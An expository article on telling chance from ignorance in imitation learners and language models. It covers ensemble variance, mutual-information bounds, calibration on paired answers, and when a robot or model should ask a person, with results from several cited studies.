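The drawback is the second policy, which the designers have to train and the robot has to run. On the real robot, the comparison added 89 milliseconds to the 170 that the policy takes to generate a plan, and detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 73%. With four policies, accuracy rose to 78% but the delay grew to 251 milliseconds. A comparison at a single moment took 32 milliseconds and still reached 70%.

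Römer and colleagues also tried replacing the second policy with a copy of the first with randomly disturbed weights. This avoided training a second policy and reached 68%. Even their normal pairs start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the order of the later training data, so they may well share that model's mistakes and produce the same wrong action.

### Disagreement that leaves the average unchanged

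Variance between networks can also miss ignorance when the networks' average actions agree but their predicted habits don't. The table compares pairs of networks at the obstacle. The third column gives the expected variance when one action is drawn from each network. The last column gives a lower bound on mutual information, calculated for narrow bell curves around each action.

| Predictions of the two networks | Variance of their average actions | Variance of actions drawn from them | Mutual information (bits) | Lower bound (bits) |
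|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: left or right, 50/50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.22 |
| One always left, one always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| One left or right, 50/50, one always straight ahead | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.78 |

In the last row, one of the networks would hit the obstacle. The variance of the average actions is 0, as it is when both networks are right. The variance of drawn actions is lower than in the first row, so an imitator using it would ask about the known fork before the real disagreement. Only mutual information and its bound rank the three cases sensibly.

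The bound comes from Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*. For continuous actions there is usually no exact formula for the two entropies whose difference is mutual information, but if each network outputs a mixture of bell curves, simple limits exist. Guilhoto and colleagues take a lower limit for the entropy of the combined forecast and an upper limit for the entropy of each network's own:

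$$\text{bound} \;=\; H_{\text{lower}}(\text{combined forecast}) \;-\; \sum_j w_j\,H_{\text{upper}}(\text{network } j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of network $j$. The result can't exceed the true mutual information, so a high value always indicates real disagreement.

Their most informative test simulates five particles, each of which sits in one of two wells and may hop to the other if there is enough noise. A learner with eight networks chose which simulations to run, up to 1,100 in total. Its final prediction loss was 71 when it chose by the bound, 122 by variance and 518 at random. In the other two tests, the bound only matched a simpler method that spreads its choices evenly over the possible situations, because the situations showed where several outcomes were possible.

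All three tests are artificial, and the method needs an explicit formula for each network's forecast, which diffusion and flow-matching policies don't provide. The bound is also better for ranking questions than for deciding whether to ask. When networks agree perfectly on well-separated habits, it is about 0.22 bits too low per output, or 4.4 bits too low for the 20 outputs of the particle test. A threshold that works for one robot may therefore never trigger a question on another.

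### When conflicting demonstrations do deserve a question

So far, the person's variation has been harmless. Celemin and Kober (2023), in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, instead consider a teacher who gets tired, loses concentration and makes mistakes. If the teacher sometimes demonstrates left and sometimes right, one of the two may be an error that the teacher would gladly correct. Their robot therefore asks both in unfamiliar situations and where earlier demonstrations conflict, an idea they first outlined in *Uncertainties based queries for Interactive policy learning with evaluations and corrections* (2021).

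The method detects unfamiliar situations by the variance across an ensemble. To detect conflicting demonstrations, it trains an additional network to predict the policy's mistakes. After each update, the method compares the policy's choice with every stored demonstration and records a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. The additional network learns to predict this value from the situation. If half of the demonstrations at a fork go left and half go right, the policy can match only half of them, so the predicted chance of a mistake is 50%. If the person always goes left, the predicted chance falls to 0 once the policy has learned the habit.

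Celemin and Kober call this uncertainty aleatoric, but their queries can reduce it. Suppose the teacher picks the correct one of two actions 60% of the time. The majority of 11 answers is then correct 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers is correct 98% of the time. More answers reveal which action the teacher means to demonstrate, even though they don't make the teacher more consistent.

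In the simulations, 40% of the teacher's answers were wrong. In a pole-balancing game, a method that asked only about unfamiliar situations scored 107.6 out of 200. When it also asked about conflicts, the score rose to 129.3, and it reached 198.2 if the teacher answered those extra questions without mistakes. The extra questions helped in all four games even without more careful answers, but in this one most of the gain came from assuming that the teacher pays attention when asked.

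A study with 14 people who had no background in robotics or machine learning suggests that such questions can help real teachers. Each participant spent ten minutes teaching a skiing game with each version of the system, and a smiley on the screen signalled a query.

| When the system asked | Final score (closer to 0 is better) | Corrections and ratings given | Mental demand (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
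| Never | −15,387 | 14,473 | 68 |
| In unfamiliar situations | −10,872 | 13,196 | 59 |
| After conflicting feedback | −8,554 | 12,049 | 45 |
| In both cases | −7,752 | 10,432 | 43 |

Participants were most satisfied when the system asked only about conflicts, and found the system slightly more irritating when it asked in both cases. The group was small, but the result contradicts the assumption that asking about a person's inconsistency always wastes time. However, the experiment favors such questions because the game has better and worse moves, so inconsistent teaching is usually a mistake, and because the system aims to find the best move at each point.

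Cohen and colleagues' imitator has to reproduce the person's variation, so taking a majority vote would fail. At the obstacle, the predicted chance of a mistake stays near 50% however many answers the person gives, so the robot keeps asking. Celemin and Kober's method partly fixes this by counting a teacher's silence as approval if an alert lasts longer than about 1.3 seconds. A person who doesn't care which side the robot takes would probably say nothing, and the robot would settle on one side. That is fine if the robot only needs to get past the obstacle, but it would no longer reproduce how the person acts.

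Asking about conflicts is therefore right when the person would correct the variation on reflection, and can answer more reliably than before or at least often enough for the right action to become the most common answer. It is also right when the variation has a cause that the imitator can't observe. Suppose a driver avoids the weak bridge only with a heavy load, and the truck has no load sensor. After enough demonstrations, all the imitator's candidate policies may agree on a 50/50 split between crossing and avoiding the bridge, so it will sometimes cross with a heavy load. The driver knows the load and would choose correctly every time. A trigger that responds only to epistemic uncertainty would no longer ask, even though each answer would prevent a possible accident.

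## Telling chance from ignorance with two answers to the same question

When a driver's choice depends on a load that the imitator can't sense, the choice looks random if the imitator gets only one answer about each load. But two independent answers about the same truck on the same morning would always match, because the load determines the choice. Two answers from person R, who tosses a coin, would match only half the time.

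### Why one answer per situation is not enough

Suppose a company has 1,000 forks, each with its own driver, and the imitator can't tell the forks apart. Either every driver tosses a coin, like R, or every driver always takes the same road, like D, with about half of them always going left. With one answer per fork, the imitator sees about 500 lefts in both cases, so no analysis of those answers can show which kind of driver gave them. With two answers per fork, drivers who toss coins give left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right about 250 times each. Drivers with fixed roads give only left-left and right-right, about 500 times each.

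*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with X-ray scans. For every scan in a group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, and the model can't tell them apart. One doctor's opinion per scan fits both explanations, but a second doctor's opinion on each scan shows which is right.

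*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 theorem by the statistician Rina Foygel Barber that makes this limit precise. The theorem applies to methods that see each situation at most once and assume nothing about how the probabilities vary between situations. For these methods, any valid confidence interval for the probability of left must also be a valid prediction interval for the answer itself, so it usually has to include 0 or 1. For an expert who tosses a coin, the interval may have to cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

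The imitators discussed so far avoid the problem because they face the same choice repeatedly, or because they assume that only certain policies are possible, and those assumptions can be wrong. Johnson and colleagues built a yes-or-no problem in which the true probability of a yes changes quickly in one region, and gave several methods 25,000 situations with two answers each. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a method that assumes a certain smoothness) missed the rapid changes and still reported almost no uncertainty there. Both treated the two answers as unrelated examples.

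### Letting the model see the first answer

Johnson and colleagues instead train the model to predict both answers. It predicts the first from the situation alone, then is given that answer and predicts the second. They call this "cheating", after a student who peeks at someone else's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

Let $p(a)$ be the probability the model gives to action $a$ as the first answer, and $p(a\,|\,a)$ the probability it gives to $a$ as the second answer after seeing $a$ as the first. The measure of ignorance is

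$$V(a) \;=\; p(a)\,\big(p(a\,|\,a) - p(a)\big)$$

For drivers like D, seeing one "left" raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 1, so $V$ is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For coin-tossers the probability stays at 1/2, so $V$ is 0. If drivers who always go left, drivers who always go right and coin-tossers are equally common, the probability rises to 5/6 and $V$ is 1/6.

These numbers equal the variance between candidates. An ensemble calculates that variance from its own members, whatever the truth is, while the pair model learns it from how often real answers match.

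People have to answer twice only during training. Afterwards, the model proposes an action, treats it as if a person had given it, and checks how much more probable that action becomes. An imitator can therefore run the test before deciding whether to ask a person, but it has to score one action twice.

### Second-order calibration

A forecast is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, among all the situations where it gives left a probability of 50%, people go left half the time. The 50/50 forecast meets this standard for both coin-tossers and drivers with fixed roads. Second-order calibration also requires the model to estimate correctly the variance of the true probabilities among the situations it treats alike. That variance is 0 for coin-tossers and 1/4 for drivers with fixed roads.

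Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is second-order calibrated. The main step is short. Let $d(a)$ be the true probability of $a$, which may differ from one situation in the group to the next. Two independent answers in the same situation are both $a$ with probability $d(a)^2$. A model with calibrated pair forecasts therefore satisfies

$$p(a) = \mathbb{E}[d(a)], \qquad p(a)\,p(a\,|\,a) = \mathbb{E}[d(a)^2]$$

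and so

$$V(a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[d(a)^2] - \mathbb{E}[d(a)]^2 \;=\; \mathrm{Var}\big(d(a)\big)$$

The argument also runs backwards. The averages, variances and covariances of the true probabilities determine the probability of every pair.

This method can work even if the true policy is outside the model class. A model too small to distinguish two kinds of fork can still learn that two answers at the same fork match, so it can measure the epistemic uncertainty caused by its limited capacity. The model must be calibrated on pairs of answers, which ordinary training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

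The term "epistemic calibration" can mislead, because *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines it using only the average of each distribution that a model predicts. An imitator that described every coin-tosser as "certainly left or certainly right, each equally likely" would pass, because the average is still 1/2.

### What the model can promise

If the pair forecasts are calibrated, the expected squared gap between the forecast and the true probability equals $V$. For any failure rate β, the gap therefore exceeds $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ in at most a fraction β of cases. With a $V$ of 0.0001 and a β of 5%, the true probability is within 4.5 percentage points of the forecast in at least 95% of cases. With a $V$ of 0.01 and the same β, the margin is 45 points, which is almost useless.

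An imitator often needs a weaker promise, that it won't do something the demonstrator never does. For this, Johnson and colleagues define a confidence score,

$$C(a) \;=\; \frac{p(a)}{p(a\,|\,a)}$$

The chance that the demonstrator never takes action $a$ is at most $1 - C(a)$, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $d(a)$ is above zero with probability at least $C(a) = \mathbb{E}[d(a)]^2/\mathbb{E}[d(a)^2]$.

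| Drivers at forks the model can't tell apart | Proposed action | $p(a)$ | $p(a\,\vert\,a)$ | $V$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All toss a coin | left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half always go left, half always right | left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All cross the bridge one morning in 100 | bridge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| One in 100 always crosses, the rest never do | bridge | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
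| One in 100 always crosses, the rest never do | other road | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The third and fourth rows have the same forecast, but crossing the bridge is faithful imitation in the third and almost certainly wrong in the fourth. An agent that refuses improbable actions would refuse to cross in both cases, while one that asks a human when $1-C$ exceeds 5% would ask only in the fourth.

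In the last row, the system following that rule acts without asking, although one driver in 100 never takes the other road. Mutual information also misses this confident minority. The advantage of this rule is that its threshold is a probability of doing something the person never does, so designers know to set it below 1% if they want to catch a 1% risk. The guarantee still holds only on average over situations like those in training. Johnson and colleagues note that their model is overconfident outside that range, so on a first snowy morning it would need a separate test for unfamiliar situations.

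When an action fails the test, they suggest declining to respond, drawing another action, or searching for the most probable action that passes. An imitator that can ask a person has reason to do that instead. Redrawing until an action passes avoids forbidden actions, but it also changes how often each remaining action occurs.

### Catching a mistake that every candidate shares

Pairs of answers can also measure the error in a model's forecasts. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent answers, each scored 1 for A and 0 for B, let $p$ be the model's forecast probability of A, and let $d$ be the demonstrator's true probability of A. The product $(y_1-p)(y_2-p)$ averages exactly $(d-p)^2$, the squared error of the forecast. Chance variation cancels out because the two answers vary independently.

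Comparing two answers to the same question catches the shared error that the top-set rule misses when the demonstrator always chooses A but the one remaining candidate gives A a probability of 2/3. Each answer then differs from the prediction by 1/3, so the product is 1/9 for every pair, and its square root is the correct gap of 1/3. For a demonstrator who really chooses A two times in three, the products average 0.

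Johnson and colleagues turn these products into a confidence interval that needs no assumptions about the demonstrator or the model. They divide each product by the model's estimated variance, or by a chosen minimum if that is larger, and take an upper confidence limit for the average. They then multiply the estimated variances by this limit to get a corrected interval. Their demonstration used a million pairs and a minimum of 0.0004. With these settings, the interval at a failure rate of 5% extends about 9 percentage points either way, even if the estimated variances need no correction. A minimum that is too small makes the interval very wide, and one that is too large gives the same width everywhere.

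Pairs can also correct the uncertainty of a model that has already been trained, as Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*. Suppose an ensemble forecasts 50% for left and reports a variance of 0.01, but in such situations 30% of pairs are left-left. The true variance is 0.30 − 0.50² = 0.05, so the correction replaces 0.01 with 0.05. The method adds a little random noise to the model's outputs, which smooths the relationship between those outputs and the true variance enough to estimate it. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error then falls with the square root of the number of pairs, and Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can do better. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many pairs.

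### Pictures, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested pair training on small pictures of animals and vehicles, each labeled by at least 50 people. The model had to predict the share of people who would give each label. They also made harder versions. In one, they split each label at random into three, which adds only chance. In another, they applied the same shuffle to the pixels in the middle of every picture, which leaves people's labels unchanged and adds only ignorance. Each cell of the table gives the variance a method predicted, followed by its actual squared error.

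| Version | Pair model | Ensemble of eight | All variation counted as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.054, 0.052 | 0.014, 0.053 | 0.142, 0.065 |
| Added chance | 0.032, 0.028 | 0.007, 0.027 | 0.574, 0.034 |
| Added ignorance | 0.280, 0.286 | 0.028, 0.289 | 0.354, 0.314 |
| Both | 0.153, 0.150 | 0.014, 0.148 | 0.682, 0.161 |

The pair model's predicted error follows its real error in every row. The ensemble is about as accurate but underestimates its error by a factor of about 4 on the original pictures and 10 on the shuffled ones. A trigger based on the ensemble would fire too rarely where the model had learned least. The last column shows the opposite mistake, since its estimate of ignorance quadrupled when Johnson and colleagues added pure chance, even though the real error fell by half. The first and last rows are averages of eight training runs, while each of the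 middle rows comes from one. The table shows the better of two pair models. The other, a standard network, also did well but underestimated its error somewhat.

In the second test, a small language model learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" from true statements chosen at random, which might name the digit, spell it, or call it even or odd. Early digits came up often in training and late ones rarely. The model had learned that the 236th digit is eight. It gave the true statement "Sure, it's spelled with 5 letters" a probability of only 0.8%, because there are many other ways to answer, but the confidence score was 0.96. It hadn't learned the 2,506th digit, and there it gave "That's an even number" a higher probability, 2.5%, but the confidence score was only 0.53.

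That score is close to the 0.5 expected from a pure guess, since half of all digits are even. For the same unknown digit, "spelled with 5 letters" scored 0.28, close to the expected 0.3, since three of the ten digits (three, seven and eight) fit. Other scores were less accurate. Two statements that the digit was six scored 0.25 and 0.29, but the probability of six is 0.1 if all ten digits are equally likely.

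Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit of $1-C$, and filtering by the score gave fewer false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement between repeated samples. A few scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. The false statement that "eight" has eight letters scored about 15,000, because the model gave it a low probability as a first answer and a far lower one as a second answer. Asking a human only when the score is low would have let this statement through, so Johnson and colleagues recommend using the score's distance from 1 in either direction.

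The third test is closest to the truck without a load sensor. An agent has to cross a grid with a frozen lake of nine squares, one of which is unsafe. The experts always know which square is unsafe and avoid it, but the model sees it in only half of the episodes. A model trained by simple imitation would learn to cross the lake at random when the unsafe square is hidden. Johnson and colleagues trained on pairs of expert routes that shared the same unsafe square, then rejected any route whose score was more than 0.05 from 1.

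If all nine squares are equally likely to be unsafe, a route over three of them is unsafe one time in three. If the experts use that route with the same probability whenever it is safe, $C$ is 2/3, and the rule rejects it. In the examples shown, the model crossed the lake when the unsafe square was visible and went around when it was hidden. It also rejected some safe routes when the square was visible. Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and give no success rates. The trigger works here because the experts' shared knowledge makes their answers match. The model's uncertainty about the hidden square is epistemic, even though no number of single demonstrations would reduce it.

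### What more than two answers add

Pairs of answers to the same question determine the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. Suppose that in one group of drivers, one in eight always goes left, one in eight always goes right, and the rest toss a coin each morning. In a second group, half the drivers go left three mornings in four, and the other half go right three mornings in four. In both groups, the probability of going left has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/16, so two choices by the same driver match 62.5% of the time. Yet a quarter of the drivers in the first group always take the same road, and none in the second group do.

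Even three answers don't distinguish these groups, because all three agree 43.75% of the time in both. Four answers all agree 34% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second. The difference is clear with ten answers, which all agree 25% of the time in the first group and 6% in the second.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if it predicts the whole distribution of true probabilities among the situations it treats alike. They prove that such a model's aleatoric estimate equals the average true entropy in those situations, and its epistemic estimate (the mutual information) equals the average KL divergence of the true distributions from their mean. They assume nothing about the people or the situations. With $k$ answers per situation and two possible actions, a model that matches the distribution of answers perfectly can still have an average error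 of up to $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ in the probabilities. This bound is 35 percentage points for two answers and 5 for a hundred.

*ProbabilityBench* (2026) tested a model on a credit-risk task where the true probabilities are known. With two answers per case, the model's distance from the correct distribution of pairs was only 0.017, but its distance from the full distribution was 0.144.

Two answers are enough for some purposes. If aleatoric uncertainty is measured as $4d(1-d)$, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a fixed habit, its average is exactly twice the share of pairs that differ. The general guarantee in Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues requires about 74,000 pairs per group of similar situations to estimate this average within 0.1 with 95% confidence. By a standard bound for averages, about 740 pairs are enough if we count the pairs that differ. Entropy is much harder to estimate, and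 their guarantee for it requires a number of situations that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Their practical method starts with an ordinary model and groups situations by its forecast. For each situation in a group, it records the shares of the $k$ answers, then uses the collection of these records as the group's prediction. They tried it on about 36,000 pictures of faces, each labeled with an emotion by ten people. The average true entropy was 0.6 nats. With one answer per picture, that answer always has a 100% share, so the method estimates no chance variation, and its error was 0.615. The error fell to 0.349 with two answers, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten.

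On the animal and vehicle pictures, two answers gave an error of 0.307, about the same as an ensemble of eight networks, and fifty answers gave 0.026. The smallest errors make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers calculated the "true" entropy from the same number of answers. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but calculating it from ten tosses gives 0.92 bits on average. The method's estimate and the "true" entropy are both too low in this way, so the measured error leaves out the bias they share.

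### Showing a language model its own answer

Collecting pairs takes people's time, so it would be convenient to use only the second half of the test. This means adding a language model's answer to its prompt and asking the same question again, which is a form of iterative prompting. If the next forecast shifts towards that answer, the model presumably hadn't learned it.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested such a method on predictions of single words. The sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. Their method takes several likely next words from a small model. For each one, it builds a prompt from the original text, the candidate word and the original text again, then measures the entropy of the model's new prediction. The score is the lowest of these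 entropies. A low score means that at least one candidate made the model nearly certain, which suggests that its original uncertainty came from ignorance.

They had no pairs of human answers to check the scores against, so they used a model about nine times as large. If the large model was confident where the small one wasn't, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. The method did better than random guessing. But when both models were uncertain because neither had learned a fact, this standard counted their uncertainty as chance, so it can't show how the method handles such facts. In a simpler artificial test, a model copied the supplied answer when a question had a fixed answer, even if the supplied answer was wrong, and didn't copy it when the answers were random.

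The method assumes that the model treats its own earlier answer like an independent answer from someone who knows. Pair training teaches this directly, but ordinary text may teach other habits. Suppose a model repeats whatever is in its prompt 30% of the time and otherwise uses its normal forecast. After seeing "left", its forecast for person R rises from 50% to 65%, and $C$ falls to 0.77. With a threshold of 5%, the imitator would ask about every coin toss. Conversely, if a model has learned to avoid repetition, its forecast for person D might stay at 50% after it sees "left". $C$ would then be 1, and the method would miss the model's ignorance.

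The test also misses confident errors. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%, showing it that answer can raise the probability by only one percentage point. Paired human answers would expose the error during training, but the model's own answers contain no new information about the person.

### When the second answer is not independent

All the calculations assume that the second answer depends on the situation and not on the first answer. But a person who remembers the first question may repeat their answer to be consistent. Suppose R does so 80% of the time and otherwise tosses the coin again. The two answers then match 90% of the time, and $V$ comes out at 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, close to the 0.25 for drivers with fixed roads. Collecting more pairs does not correct this error, so the imitator keeps asking about a coin toss.

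The reverse mistake is more dangerous. If drivers who each stick to one road name the other road in half of their second answers, because they think the questioner wants an alternative, the pairs match only half the time and $V$ is 0. The imitator then mistakes a fixed habit for chance and may drive over the weak bridge without asking.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator can't get a true second answer by asking again, because by then the driver knows the first answer and the truck is already on the road. Designers could show the driver a record of the same situation weeks later, mixed in with others. The record would have to include whatever the driver knew at the time. If it left out the truck's load, the driver would have to guess, and the load's effect on the answers would look like chance again.

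Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues get independent answers by asking different people, and they accept that some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once. Asking different people keeps memory of the first answer from influencing the second, but it also adds the differences between people to the variation in the answers. If one driver always goes left and another always goes right, answers from drivers picked at random match half the time, and the pair model treats the difference between the drivers as chance. That is correct for an imitator of the whole pool of drivers, but an imitator of one particular driver would choose at random at a fork where that driver always goes the same way.

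## Language models: several right answers, missing context and missing knowledge

A language model learns to imitate many people at once by predicting the next word in text they wrote. In imitation learning terms, the text so far is the history, the next word is the action, and the model's probabilities are a forecast of what a writer would put next. Most models then get further training that rewards answers people rate highly. This moves them away from pure imitation, but they still produce text by drawing words from such a forecast.

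A model may split its probability evenly between two answers because people answer the question differently, as they would if asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen*. The question may also leave out needed context. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. Or the model may not have learned the question's single right answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the first two cases by whether more detail would help. Knowing the reader's age and interests would help with a request for a good book, but a request for a poem has endless good answers however precise it is.

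Each case needs a different response. If a question has several right answers, such as a request to name a princess, the model can pick one. If context is missing, such as which film the user means, the model should ask the user. If the model doesn't know a fact, it should look it up or ask an expert. The user usually can't supply that fact, since they asked because they didn't know it.

### When a question has several right answers

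Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether common uncertainty scores still detect ignorance when a question has more than one right answer. They needed to know how often each answer should occur, so they counted how often English Wikipedia states each fact. It mentions Elsa as a princess in *Frozen* 188 times and Anna 91 times, so they set the true distribution at 67% to 33%. They added such distributions to two existing question sets to create MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553.

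The model's epistemic error is then the KL divergence of its forecast from the true distribution. The table shows how often each uncertainty score correctly ranks a pair of questions by this error, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges cover six small open models.

| Uncertainty score | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
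| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network that reads the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Semantic entropy groups 30 sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one, and computes the entropy across the groups. Like the other scores, it works well on ordinary quiz questions and poorly on the new ones. Iterative prompting, which shows a model its own answer, also fails on the new questions, although it was designed for questions with several answers.

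Tomov and colleagues explain why the scores work when only one answer is right. The error is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. If a forecast over two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, each has a probability of 1/2, so the error is 1 bit whichever is right. High entropy therefore guarantees a high error. The error can also be high when entropy is low, but this can't happen very often if the model is well trained. Suppose its average error is 0.3 bits, and it gives some answer a probability of at least 90% on 60% of the questions. When one of these confident forecasts is wrong, the error is at least 3.3 bits, so at most 0.3/(3.3 × 0.6), or 15%, of them can be wrong. High mutual information also guarantees a high error, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the average forecast.

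Neither argument holds if several answers may be right. For any forecast over $K$ answers, the true distribution might match the forecast exactly, or it might put all its probability on the forecast's least likely answer, in which case the error is at least $\log_2 K$ bits. We can't determine which from the forecast alone, just as we can't use it to distinguish person R from person D at the fork. High mutual information doesn't prove that the error is high either. If three models are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), their mutual information is 1.58 bits, but their average forecast is nearly perfect.

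That example shows a problem with both the test and the score. The imitator that considers "always left", "always right" and "fair coin" equally likely also makes a perfect forecast for person R, but it is still right to ask. Tomov and colleagues measure how wrong a forecast is, whereas a trigger should measure how much the imitator has yet to learn. The two should still rise together on average, so a score of 0.51 counts against mutual information, at least with only three models.

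The Wikipedia counts are also an imperfect guide to how people answer, because they measure how often writers mention a fact rather than how often people give it as an answer. Two other collections of text gave similar distributions, but they have the same limitation. A model that always outputs "fuel" has an error of about 2.7 bits in this test, even though its answer is always correct. It imitates people poorly, but this does no harm to a user who wanted one component. Tomov and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions behave much like this, with zero entropy on most questions.

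Better models may make the problem worse. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's ranking score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA as the models grew, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Varied answers from a small model usually reflect missing knowledge, but those from a large model may reflect several right answers it has learned.

### Scores that rise and fall for the wrong reasons

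Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated the causes of uncertainty by writing three versions of each question. Each set starts from a question with a list of right answers. One version adds detail until only one answer fits, another accepts any answer on the list, and the third removes a key detail so that nobody could answer without asking. After people had checked all 539 sets, the team tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models.

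Having several right answers raised the uncertainty scores. If a model spreads its probability evenly over $N$ good answers, each gets $1/N$ and looks $\log_2 N$ bits uncertain, or 3 bits for eight answers. Missing details lowered the scores, because the models settled on one reading of the question and answered it consistently. Their scores on these questions were lower than on questions they got wrong, and they almost never asked for clarification.

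A designer can't correct both errors with one threshold, because raising it to avoid pointless questions about princesses means missing even more of the prompts that lack a detail.

Goloburda and colleagues count any valid answer as correct, so their results are less bleak than those of Tomov and colleagues. They measured how much an uncertainty score helps a model decide which answers to withhold, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (as good as hindsight). Semantic entropy averaged 0.59 when only knowledge could be missing, 0.43 when questions had several right answers, and 0.44 when some questions lacked details. All the scores were lower in the last two settings but still useful. When only knowledge could be missing, GPT-4.1's own statements of confidence reached 0.86.

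Comparing answers from different models can also catch some confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that models disagreed more when an answer was wrong than when it was right, even where a single model's answers hardly varied. The difference shrank where a model's answers varied widely, which is where having several right answers causes the most trouble.

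### A fact the imitator can't see

The driver whose truck has no load sensor looks random only because the imitator can't see the load. *ProbabilityBench* constructs similar cases. In its credit world, a company defaults if its cash and other resources, plus a hidden adjustment, fall short of its obligations. These quantities determine the outcome, but the imitator reads only a memo about the company. If the memo leaves out the cash buffer, companies with identical memos can have different outcomes, and the lowest error any reader can achieve rises. It rises further if the memo also leaves out the debt about to fall due.

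We can call the driver L and assume that half of all mornings have heavy loads. The imitator has learned that L takes the bridge when the load is light and avoids it when the load is heavy. Without knowing the load, it forecasts 50/50, as it does for R and D. Knowing the load would lower the forecast's entropy from 1 bit to 0.

| Person | Entropy of the forecast (bits) | What the choice reveals about the policy (bits) | What the hidden fact reveals about the choice (bits) | Sensible response |
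|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, who tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | Act |
| D, before the first answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ask which road to take |
| L, whose load is hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 | Ask about the load |

If the imitator acts alone for L, it drives a heavy truck over the weak bridge on a quarter of all mornings. Asking L which road to take prevents this, but the imitator's prediction for the next morning is still 50/50, so it has to ask every day. Asking about the load also takes a question a day, but a warehouse worker or a scale could provide the answer instead of L. One answer is also enough for every fork where the choice depends on weight, so on a round with ten such forks the imitator asks one question instead of ten.

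The imitator can find out whether a fact matters by recording it along with the person's choices. If L were tossing a coin, the chance of the choices fitting the load rule ten mornings in a row would be only 1 in 1,024. In most real cases, a fact explains only part of the variation. For example, in *ProbabilityBench*'s peer-review world, a hidden adjustment shifts the committee's score in 28% of cases, so even a reader who knows everything about a paper's quality can't always predict the decision.

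Both measures in the table can be zero even when the imitator badly needs to ask. Suppose it doesn't know whether L takes the bridge with light loads or with heavy ones. Learning only L's choice wouldn't help it identify the rule, because each rule predicts the bridge on half of all mornings. Learning only the load wouldn't help it predict the choice, because it doesn't know the rule. An imitator that valued each question separately would therefore ask neither and keep choosing its route at random, although asking about both the choice and the load on the same morning would reveal the rule immediately. The top-set rule fails here too, since without the load both candidates predict 50/50 and the query probability is 0.

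### Asking which question the user meant

For a language model, the hidden fact is often what the user meant. A common way to measure this kind of uncertainty is to have the model write several more specific versions of the question, answer each, and see how much the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that the result also depends on what the model knows. If the model knows only one of the *Jungle Book* films, it may name the same actor for both, which hides the ambiguity. If it doesn't know the answer to a clear question, it may answer two wordings of it differently, which makes the question look ambiguous.

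Nahum and colleagues therefore leave the answers out. Their method lists possible readings of the question, merges those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the remaining readings. It separated ambiguous from clear questions with a score of 63.3, compared with 60.9 for the best method that uses answers, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The gain is small and the detector is still weak, but it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. A trigger based only on readings would also lead to some needless questions. Nahum and colleagues mention that "the tallest building in the world" could refer to the highest occupied floor or the highest tip, but the same building may be the tallest by both measures.

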